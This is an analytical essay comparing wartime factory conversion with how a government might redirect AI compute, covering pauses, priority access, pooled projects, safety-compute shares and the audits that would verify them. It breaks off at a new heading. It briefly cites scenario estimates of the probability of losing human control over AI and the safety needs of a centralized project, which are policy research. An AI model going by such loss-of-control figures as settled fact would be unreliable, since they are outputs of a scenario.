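# How redirecting AI compute and talent differs from converting industry for war

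## How factories were converted for war, and how long it took

Industrial mobilization is the shift of a country's factories, workers and materials from civilian production to the needs of a war. The best-known example is the United States between 1940 and 1945, when carmakers successfully switched to making bombers, aircraft engines and tanks, though it took them years. Governments now have a reason to ask how fast a similar shift could go in artificial intelligence. In an emergency, a state might want the data centers, models and research staff of private AI companies to work on something other than their owners' products. This would not require refitting factories, which suggests a much quicker change than the one in the 1940s. But private firms own most of these assets, the hardware depends on suppliers in many countries, and few people know how to use it well.

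Compute is processing capacity, which AI companies buy as specialized chips called accelerators and install in data centers. In training, those chips process large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs its task well. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running a finished model to produce something, such as an answer or a piece of software.

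### Conversion, expansion and redirection

Donald Nelson, who chaired the War Production Board from January 1942, described conversion as getting war goods out of machines that had been making something else. He was speaking at a conference with trade editors, and the Board published the transcript as *Converting Industry* (1942). His meaning is narrower than the loose use of the word for everything that happened to American industry in those years. Expansion means building new plant, such as a wartime factory or a data center today. Redirection changes less than either, because the same machines or people get a different job or a different user without any rebuilding.

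Redirection was common in the war too. Motor vehicles and their parts, which the car industry already knew how to make, accounted for more than 70 percent of its munitions output in 1940 and more than 56 percent in 1941. That work needed little or no conversion, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces.

Most of the growth in aircraft output came from plants or extensions that companies built after 1939, rather than from car lines converted to make bombers. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943. New assembly plants produced a little over 35 percent of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944, and twelve prewar aircraft plants, greatly enlarged, produced more than half. Carmakers supplied most of the roughly 30 percent of airframe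 weight that aircraft companies subcontracted, and they built more than half of all engine horsepower under license, but they did much of this work in new buildings. Buick and Studebaker both built new engine plants, because no car company would give up its own production lines unless all its competitors did the same.

By early 1942 that option was running out. Philip Reed, one of Nelson's officials, told the same conference that any further new plant would be tiny compared with the need, and that the most critical machine tools were already committed. That left equipment in civilian use, most of which, he admitted, did not suit the work. His staff had to search one company's shops after another for two half-suitable sets of tools that could be combined into one usable set.

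### The stages of lead time

Lead time is the time between a government's decision to act and useful output at the intended scale. For a wartime factory, it had seven stages: decision, legal order, design transfer, tooling, staffing, supply and the increase to full output.

The decision to convert could be the slowest step. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, but his government began cutting car production only in August 1941 and stopped it only at the end of January 1942. Officials also had to decide what they wanted. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) quotes a senior Army ordnance officer who complained that the program for most items had changed at least seven times in fifteen months. The next step was the order or contract. In the summer of 1940, a dispute over profits and taxes delayed most aircraft contracts until the autumn.

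Design transfer means giving drawings, sample parts and methods to a company that has never made the product. In 1940 William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to direct defense production, told reporters that design alone took months before production could start (Time, *Mr. Knudsen's Eggs*). Transfer also burdened the firms doing the teaching. Reed described early arms contractors so swamped with visitors from other firms that they asked whether their job was to train or to produce.

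Tooling included general machine tools, the dies that shape metal, and the jigs that hold parts in place. It cost more than the buildings. Of the money invested in aircraft plants under Army Air Forces supervision, 61 percent went to machinery and equipment and 35 percent to construction. Late tools could leave a finished building only partly usable. Martin's bomber plant at Omaha was due to have all its machine tools by January 1, 1942, but had only half of them by then, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the Air Forces history.

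The shortage of managers and engineers was at least as serious a problem as the shortage of line workers. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and only a small core of those employees had ever run an aircraft program. Supply shortages could also idle a plant that had everything else it needed. In March 1942, Robert Lovett of the War Department reported that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it could get the aluminum.

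The last stage was increasing production from the first finished article to full output. Boeing's workforce in Seattle spent 35,400 hours on each B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

Adding up the seven stages would give too long an answer, since they overlap. In August 1940 the War Department let manufacturers buy jigs, dies and materials before the plant contracts existed. A company can train riveters while builders are still putting on the roof. What fixes the date is the longest chain of stages in which each has to wait for the one before. If stage $j$ takes $d_j$ months and cannot begin until every stage $i$ that it depends on has finished, it finishes at

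$$F_j = d_j + \max_i F_i$$

and the lead time is the finishing time of the last stage. Take some invented figures: twelve months to put up a building, fifteen to make the special tools, six to train the workers, and eight more to reach full output once all three are ready. The sum is 41 months, but the lead time is 23. A ready-made building would save nothing at all. Quicker toolmaking would save up to three months, after which the building would be the obstacle.

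Something very like this happened with aircraft engines. These are the average times to full operation in *Expansion of Aircraft Production*:

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, of which 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Switch an operating aircraft plant to another type | 28 months |
| Build a new aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
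| Bring an operating plant up to a higher schedule | about 21 months |

Converting an engine factory took about as long as building one, because making the special machinery took about as long as constructing a new plant. The 28 months for a change of aircraft type were less disruptive than they sound, because the plant usually kept making the old model while it prepared for the new one. Across all kinds of plant, conversion was usually quicker than new construction, though these averages suggest that the margin was often small.

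The main obstacle also changed over time. Machine tools were short until the end of 1942. As they became plentiful, aluminum became the main complaint until the summer of 1943, and then officials began to worry about labor. People inside the program did not always agree on what was causing delays. In March 1943, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed late deliveries on bad management, while the Air Forces blamed a lack of materials.

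### Three plants

Only two companies from outside the aircraft industry, General Motors and Ford, assembled complete aircraft on a large scale, and they took different approaches.

The end of car production left five General Motors plants on the East Coast without work. They had been making finished cars, bodies, batteries and fittings such as door handles. On January 21, 1942, the company grouped them into the Eastern Aircraft Division to build two carrier planes designed by Grumman, the Wildcat fighter and the Avenger torpedo bomber. The Navy sent letters of intent in February and signed contracts in late March, two months after the division was formed.

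To convert the plants, crews took out assembly lines, ovens and presses, and at Linden, New Jersey, they raised the entire roof by 26 feet. Each of the two final assembly plants also needed an airfield. Upholstery was about the only work that carried over easily from cars. Transferring the designs was awkward too, because Grumman did not have the thousands of drawings that a car company expected to work from. Eastern's staff had to make full-size drawings from the parts themselves, and each aircraft had more than 10,000 parts. Grumman supplied ten aircraft held together with removable screws so that trainees could take them apart and put them back together.

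Eastern finished its first Wildcat in September 1942, eight months after the division began, and its first Avenger in November, from parts that Grumman had made. By the end of the year it had delivered 23 Wildcats and three Avengers. Monthly Avenger output reached 75 in June 1943, 100 in July and 215 in November, and Grumman stopped building the type in December. So this conversion, which had a proven design and a cooperative original maker, took eight to ten months to produce an aircraft and almost two years to take over Avenger production from Grumman.

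Ford built its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, on an empty site. The bomber program's assembly contracts date from February and March 1941, and the plant delivered its first complete B-24 in September 1942. Eighteen months to a first aircraft was average for a new assembly plant, but output then rose much more slowly than average. Ford meant to build bombers the way it built cars, on a moving line with costly tooling for a fixed design, but the Army kept changing the B-24, and each change meant reworking the line. Critics nicknamed the plant "Will it Run," according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In September 1943 the Air Forces' procurement command seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management.

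Of the 6,791 complete B-24s that Ford eventually delivered, 5,476 came in 1944 and 1945. Accounts of the best month differ. The Henry Ford, a museum, gives 453 aircraft in April 1944, while *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives a peak of 428 that August. Either figure means roughly one bomber per working hour. The plant's peak monthly output by weight was half that of the whole German airframe industry. Ford took at least three years to reach this level of production.

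Chrysler's tank arsenal at Warren, Michigan, was also a new plant, but it produced its first tank much sooner. HistoryNet's article on Knudsen dates the contract to August 1940, the ground-breaking to September 12 and the first M3 medium tank to April 27, 1941. That is about eight months from contract to first tank, roughly what Eastern needed to produce its first Wildcat in existing buildings. Chrysler had advantages that Ford lacked. An Army arsenal had already designed the M3, and workers there and at some locomotive factories were building it by hand. Chrysler also started before competition for machine tools was at its worst. Engine supply still became a problem, because the M3 used an aircraft engine that trainer planes also needed. Detroit's engineers had to find substitutes for the next model of tank, and Chrysler bolted five car engines together.

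### Eighteen months, and eighteen more

Knudsen had warned the War Department in 1940 that it might take a year and a half to get defense production going, because of the time needed for tools. Eighteen months from June 1940 was December 1941, the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the Coolidge Review's *The Private Sector Goes to War* concludes that he was right. New aircraft factories took longer. On the day of the attack, none of the new combat-plane factories that the government had authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Aircraft production in the first year of the war relied on older plants that had been enlarged.

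Eighteen months holds up fairly well as an estimate of the time needed for tooling and first output. Another eighteen for the plants to reach peak production brings the total to three years, or the middle of 1943. By the spring of 1941, planners were working to about that date. *The Protection of Our Homes and Our Shores* (1941), a speech given that April on the defense program, put the job at 28 billion man-hours over 27 months. The date was slightly optimistic, since Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, places the peak of munitions output in late 1943 and early 1944, and aircraft output was higher in 1944 than in 1943. Planners and industrialists before the war had been more optimistic still. As Hacker notes, they expected the entire mobilization to take eighteen months.

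### The Reuther plan

Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, told a national radio audience on December 28, 1940, that the car industry could turn out 500 fighter planes a day after six months of preparation, while the new factories would need eighteen months to two years (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). He argued that the machines already existed and stood idle. Over a year, he said, the industry used only half of its maximum capacity, and a third of its tool and die makers were out of work, on short time or in ordinary production jobs. He named particular equipment, such as the huge presses at a Cleveland body plant that could stamp aircraft parts as well as car parts. He proposed that a board of government, management and labor survey the idle capacity, break one standard fighter down into its components, and give each plant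 the parts it could make.

Carmakers disliked the plan, and they disliked the idea of labor helping to manage production at least as much. But some of the objections were sound. According to a January 1941 list in the union's own files, forging hammers in car plants struck a blow of 12,000 pounds, while aircraft engine parts needed 40,000. A typical car engine delivered about 100 horsepower and could be heavy, while a combat aircraft needed well over 1,000 horsepower and as little weight as possible. Other critics observed that machining was a small part of the labor in an airplane, so idle machine tools would help little, and that building 500 airplanes a day might take a million workers.

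Car companies maintained that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while labor leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 percent. In June 1942, with the main part of the conversion finished, about 66 percent of the car industry's machine tools were being used for war work. An undated Senate committee draft, *First Rough Draft of Outline of Possible Report*, later said the 1941 claim that car plants could not make war goods was baseless. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* concludes more mildly that the companies, "granting their sincerity," had played down what was possible.

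The 66 percent figure is weaker support for Reuther's plan than it seems, because it covers war work of every kind, and aircraft made up only a little more than a third of the industry's war contracts by then. It also came after the government had stopped car production, whereas Reuther had promised his fighters without any cut in normal output. He was fairly accurate about the speed of refitting. The industry did most of it in the five months after the last cars were built, though it had already spent more than a year building up a large munitions program. His estimate of 500 aircraft a day was far too high. Eastern Aircraft delivered 26 aircraft in its first calendar year, even with two proven designs and the whole country at war. Five hundred a day would have been nearly twice the average for all American military aircraft in 1944, when the country built about 96,000.

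Reuther had also picked the wrong product. By late 1940 the services needed bombers more than fighters, and a fighter design frozen that year would soon have been out of date. C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, made a similar objection when he debated Reuther on March 31, 1942. In the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), he complained that the plan had not specified the engine, armament or size of the aircraft, when the services wanted between 35 and 40 different types.

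Thirteen months passed between Reuther's broadcast and the end of car production. The Air Corps had reasoned in October 1940 that new aircraft assembly plants might take twenty months to build, so there was no hurry to convert car plants that would only supply them with parts. That reasoning was sound if the country needed only aircraft. An earlier decision to convert would probably have brought earlier output of tanks, guns and engines, which did not have to wait for a bomber plant.

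### A modern check: ventilators in 2020

Conversion can take far less time when the product is small and its design is finished. On March 20, 2020, early in the covid-19 pandemic, General Motors and Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker in Washington State, announced that they would work together. A week later President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets a president put government orders first, to require General Motors to make ventilators. By then the two companies were already preparing a General Motors electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. On April 8 the Department of Health and Human Services announced a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. The first ventilators left Kokomo in mid-April, and the companies completed the order in early September.

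The Kokomo line took about four weeks to produce its first unit and a little over five months to reach the full quantity, compared with eight months and nearly two years at Eastern Aircraft. Ventec already had a working ventilator that workers could assemble at workbenches, so nobody had to wait a year for special machinery. Finding parts and training assemblers took up much of the time. The conversion was still too slow for the emergency that prompted it, because the first wave of American hospital admissions peaked in April, when the line had barely started.

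## What a government would ask AI companies to do

General Motors started on its ventilator contract with a working machine to copy, a fixed quantity and a deadline. Most wartime plants also had an existing product to make, drawings or at least sample parts, and a quantity to produce. An AI company might get none of these in an emergency. If the government wants an AI system that people can safely trust with research, nobody has built one to copy. Nobody can draw up plans for it either, because developers find out what a model can do only after training it. Ordering a quantity makes little sense, because a trained model is a file that can be duplicated with almost no effort.

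The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, looks very unlike a tank contract. It is a single page that President Trump called "morally binding." It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research or who should give it up.

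Still, wartime orders were often less definite than the ventilator contract. The Army kept changing the B-24 while Ford was trying to build it. The Manhattan Project began without a finished design, and it built plants for several rival methods of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work. Some orders to AI companies would be more definite than these. An order to stop requires no design, and a model already on sale is a finished product. How definite an order can be depends on the task, and there are four tasks that a government might plausibly set.

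| Task | What would count as done | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop or slow some training | No training above a set size or capability before a set date | Whether chips are training models or serving customers |
| 2. Give the state first call on existing models | Officials can use a named model, at an agreed capacity, ahead of other users | Speed and volume of service, and whether it is the named model |
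| 3. Pool several companies' compute in one project | One body decides what the pooled chips do, and a run of the planned size finishes | Number of chips, their location and their power use |
| 4. Move compute from capability research to safety research | An agreed share goes to safety work for an agreed period | The share, provided somebody can say which work is safety work |

### Stopping or slowing training

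A pause is the easiest of these orders to write. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a very simple version in which companies must use all their compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle any chips they cannot use that way. The group thinks the US government could impose a slowdown today with almost no preparation.

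Even this rule has gaps. A company could stockpile training data for use after the pause, and its engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run. It could also have an outside firm buy inference, use it to generate and grade practice problems, and return the results as training data. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

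Which activity the order stops also matters a great deal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two voluntary measures that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

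Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The shorter 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei favors, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are all medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that an order against "training" could leave most of what drives progress unrestricted, namely the use of new models to do research.

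People also disagree about whether a government should want a full stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes that the government first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. The government would push a company's compute and staff toward inference, new applications or safety work only if the company crossed one of those thresholds.

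An outsider has a reasonable chance of checking a pause. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is possible now or in the near future to verify how much compute a company has and how it splits that compute between training and inference. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists candidate claims to check, including that a given set of chips is doing only inference.

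That would only partly solve the problem, though, because chips are also doing inference when a company's own models write code and run experiments for the next model. The inspector has to know whom the inference is for and what it produces, and chip measurements alone may not show either. The AI Futures Project would put auditors inside the companies with roughly the access of a privileged employee, though it suggests that whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough. To enforce a waiting period, the auditors would also have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, which the group expects to be workable after some trial and error.

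### First call on existing models

This is the closest AI equivalent of buying trucks from a truck maker in 1940. The product exists, its maker knows how to run it, and the government wants to be served before other customers.

A limited form of this cooperation already exists. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials examine new models before release, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Testing a model takes fairly little compute, but in an emergency an agency might want to use the model, for instance to search all the government's software for security holes, and that could take a large part of a company's capacity. Gan notes Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had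 available, so chips for government work would probably have to come from other customers or from research.

This order could therefore still specify an amount of capacity, stated as a number of requests per day at a given speed from a given date. Without that figure, "priority access" could mean anything from a few testers' accounts to most of a data center.

The state can check much of this as any customer can. It can measure how fast the model answers, and it can repeat the same test questions at intervals to see whether the company has quietly substituted a cheaper model. Amodo's list also includes the claim that the model is the exact one that passed an evaluation, which these tests can't prove.

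People outside the government have a harder time checking whether companies comply, because they may not know what the companies agreed to. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models, and that only selected companies would know the details. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it and raised the possibility of a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Secrecy is the obstacle to outside checking here, and better measuring tools would not remove it.

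### Pooling compute in one project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On July 2, 2025, the research group Epoch AI published *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* by Berg and Ho. The paper estimates how much compute such a program could bring together, assuming that the US government starts the project and pools private compute, and that spending reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak.

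Apollo peaked at about 0.8 percent of US output, which would be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho suppose three years of spending at that rate, followed by a training run of 100 days. The number of arithmetic operations in the run is then

$$C = 0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times M \times p \times t \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

where $M$ is the yearly spending, $p$ is what a dollar of hardware could do in 2025 ($2.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations a second) and $t$ is the number of seconds in 100 days. The 0.8 is the part of the money that goes on hardware, and the 1.3 is the yearly improvement in value for money. The chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, and the final 2 reflects the use of quicker, less precise arithmetic.

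Their other method is to extend the trend in the chip designer Nvidia's sales and assume that one project gets most of the American share. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia accelerator of the time, and a training run of about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Their headline estimate, which lies between the two results, is a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model known in mid-2025. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think power would not be the main obstacle, since American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could give the project's orders priority.

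Most of this is expansion rather than redirection, because the chips did not yet exist when Berg and Ho wrote. Pooling alone would have a much smaller effect. They estimate it would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest single effort and move progress forward by about one year, compared with about two for the whole program. They also assume three years of buying that began in 2025. A government that started in December 2026 would have one year left before their end date and would depend mainly on chips companies had already bought or ordered for themselves.

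The estimate assumes money and political support. It doesn't account for how a war over Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, or how much a huge government order would raise their price. Berg and Ho also concede that very large runs need a series of smaller trial runs first, which take time no matter how many chips are available. They do not predict that such a project will happen.

There are good reasons to think a government might not need to merge the AI companies into a single secret project. Steel, explosives, electricity and computing all mattered enormously to armies, and none of them came out of a secret crash program. The usual reply is that advanced AI has a choke point those technologies lacked, because training the strongest models takes an enormous number of scarce chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium. This is a better argument for controlling the chips than for merging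 the companies, because a government has easier ways to gain influence over a company. It could offer help with security in return for a say in the company's decisions, or threaten it with penalties. Unless the government wants one training run larger than any company could manage, some combination of the other three tasks would probably work as well as a merger.

Pooling would be hard to hide from an inspector, because chips can be counted and roughly located, and a site that draws several gigawatts is conspicuous. Judging when the project has succeeded is harder, because the number of operations measures the computation used in a training run, not the quality of the resulting model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what a US government project would need to be safe. Its priorities include continually checking whether the project is on track to control systems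 smarter than people, and being free to turn away from rapid development if it is not. Ford's managers at Willow Run did not have to keep reassessing whether it was safe to finish the bomber.

### Moving compute to safety research

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should eventually use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. In a model from November 2026, Gan examines who should give up the compute that such proposals would shift to safety research.

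The starting split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. Total compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research is

$$\text{pace} = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}$$

where $K$ is the company's total compute, $x$ is the share that capability research gets, and $\phi(F)$ is the research ability of the current model, which rises tenfold during takeoff. Because of the square root, halving $x$ cuts the pace at any given moment to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71 percent. With a fixed stock of chips, takeoff would then last 7.5 months longer. In the model it lasts only 4.1 months longer, because the slowed company reaches the later stages when it has more chips. A government that took away half of a company's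 capability compute might be disappointed by how little time it gained.

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Gan assumes that half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, such as by studying models already in use, and that the other half also grows with the square root of the compute dedicated to safety. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

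Taking the extra compute for safety work from customers reduces the services they get during takeoff but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means more months of exposure at each level and a longer wait for customers to get better models, and perhaps chips too. If all the chips used for capability research could serve customers after takeoff, customers would end up with 95 percent of the compute. They would then lose a lot from any delay, so the extra compute should come from them. If those chips could not serve customers, customers would lose much less from delay, and capability research should contribute as well. Assuming that customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during takeoff, capability research should contribute if their share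 of compute after takeoff would be below 63.5 percent. If the government will let them lose more than about 30 percent of those services, capability research should contribute whether or not its chips could later serve customers.

Gan's best-known numbers come from the version in which compute for safety research is taken from customers. At full speed, the probability of losing human control over AI is 75 percent. Giving safety research a constant 14.8 percent of compute lowers that to about 58 percent. The probability falls further, to 51 percent, if safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. The early compute helps more because early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less when models are weaker and chips fewer. Capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout,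 so this result comes from a different transfer than the one in task 4. Cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

These figures are outputs of a scenario, as Gan says. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would lower the 75 percent to 40, which assumes that safety research works rather well. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead, the same early spending lowers it to 14. If the danger continues after takeoff ends, a fixed split that takes as much from customers leaves the probability at about 99 percent. The advice to spend early is more reliable than any of the percentages, although it too would change if safety research became much more productive as models improved.

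Which use should give up compute also depends on the starting split. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, it becomes the better source to take from, whatever happens after takeoff. In Anthropic's accounts, paying customers made up no more than 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes from those figures that capability research should give up the compute, which is task 4. But the remainder includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 percent.

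### Telling safety research from capability research

Gan's model assumes that a regulator can see what each chip is doing and enforce the split. In practice, this may be the hardest part of the task. Much safety work also makes models more useful, and therefore easier to sell. Researchers developed training on human feedback, the standard example, partly to get AI systems to do what people intend, and it then helped turn awkward text predictors into popular chatbots. An auditor watching that work could honestly have placed it on either side of the split. The company also knows far more about its experiments than the auditor does, and it has an incentive to choose whichever label suits it.

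The AI Futures Project would avoid having to distinguish safety work from capability work by making companies publish the results of all work done on their safety compute, and nearly all of the code. A company that used this compute to make its models stronger would have to share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. But companies would hesitate to run safety experiments on their best models and newest methods if they had to publish the details, and those experiments may matter most. The group would therefore allow approved exceptions. It would also start by requiring companies to set aside only about 5 percent of their compute for safety, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capability work, and raise this minimum to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to work.

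Confusing the two kinds of research could increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tested fixed splits against 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. At the 11.5 percent limit, with customers able to use the freed chips, the regulator's worst shortfall was 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe probability. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would have eliminated that shortfall, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

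Companies do not yet keep the records that an audit would need. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but the figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. The company treats its chips as one pool and plans their use in total rather than job by job. A government that ordered an increase to, say, 20 percent would first need someone to define the categories and label the work, which could take longer than reassigning the chips.

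Without such records, a company can pledge a percentage of its compute and not deliver it, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people, and it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

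OpenAI's pledge specified a percentage but was still vague. It set no yearly amount and gave no outsider the right to check whether the company kept it. The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the company's 2023 compute, while its total kept growing. If that total doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be 2.5 percent of what OpenAI had by the middle of 2026.

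## Moving data centers and model weights to new work

Once officials have decided what they want done, reassigning chips is mostly a software task. A large AI cluster consists of thousands of accelerators on a fast network. A program called a scheduler manages the queue of jobs and assigns chips to each one, so an operator can change the cluster's work by changing the queue.

### How a cluster changes jobs

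When an operator reassigns chips that are training a model, the scheduler signals the training program to stop, and the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. The scheduler then closes the program, marks the chips as free and tests them for faults. It loads different software onto the servers. Each server reads its share of the new model's weights from storage into chip memory, the servers connect to one another, and the new job starts. If the chips were serving customers, the operator first sends new requests elsewhere and lets those in progress finish.

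Stopping and restarting a large training run takes minutes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s in which Meta's job stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. More than 90 percent of the time went to useful training, so the stops took less than 130 hours in all, or under 17 minutes each on average, including any work the cluster had to repeat. But Meta's engineers were restarting a job they knew well. A few hours is a fairer estimate for switching a cluster to different work, because new software has to be tested first.

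Car plants were much harder to switch to new work and back. Eastern Aircraft had to refit its plants before it could make Wildcats, and would have had to refit them again to return to cars, so officials in 1941 had some reason to hesitate before tearing out car lines. When a cluster changes jobs, the operator can save the old job as a file and restore it a week later, losing little more than the week. A wrong decision therefore does much less harm. A government that borrowed 10,000 chips and found no use for them could return them the same afternoon.

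These times apply only if the software already runs on those chips, the network suits the job, and the site has permission to hold the data. Otherwise, what would take hours can take months.

### Networks and chip types

Training spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after every step. In inference, a few dozen chips or fewer can handle each request separately, so an owner who builds only for inference can save money on the network between servers. Other inference work can move to such a site quickly, but training a large model there might require more construction to install new switches and cabling. Moving from training to inference is easier, since a training cluster has more network capacity than inference needs.

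The links between sites are a tighter limit. In Meta's cluster, each H100 had its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection to the rest of the network, while a whole building would have to share an ordinary long-distance line of 100 gigabits per second. If a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, were trained at two sites that exchanged a full set of updates after every step, each exchange would be two terabytes and take at least 160 seconds over that line. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take 185 days.

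Companies can get around this by laying much faster links, and Google had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers by 2023. They can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published that year, groups of chips trained separately for 500 steps between exchanges, with little or no loss of quality. That would cut the 185 days of waiting to nine hours. But the models in those tests were tiny by today's standards, and a government pooling several companies' sites for one training run would rely on engineering the companies had not done together before.

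Software also ties work to a particular maker's chips. Engineers can write most of a model's code in a common framework, but they usually tune the parts that do most of the arithmetic for one kind of chip. Nvidia's chips use its CUDA tools, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each have their own compilers, which turn code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic runs its Claude models on all three. In September 2025 it published a postmortem of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse since August. One came from a wrong setting on TPU servers, and another from a hidden error in the TPU compiler. Anthropic's engineers knew these chips well but still needed weeks to find and fix the faults.

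*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies. Anthropic says this software took "years of significant investment to build." A team without similar software would probably need months to move to an unfamiliar chip, although AI systems that write code well may be shortening that time.

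### Approval for classified work

Some emergency work would involve secrets, such as weaknesses in military software. In the United States, an official has to authorize a computer system before it may process classified data. The operator must cut the system off from public networks, control entry to the building, admit only people with security clearances, and document these measures for inspectors.

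Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing an isolated version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies. The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, and the agencies still had to accredit the system. Ford took the same time to go from an empty field to its first B-24.

Bringing the model to an already approved site is quicker. In November 2024, Anthropic and the defense software company Palantir made Claude available on an Amazon cloud system accredited for secret data. The number of chips at the site then becomes the constraint. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion adding AI capacity to its government regions, starting construction in 2026, so those regions presumably had far less capacity than the agencies wanted.

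### Colossus 1

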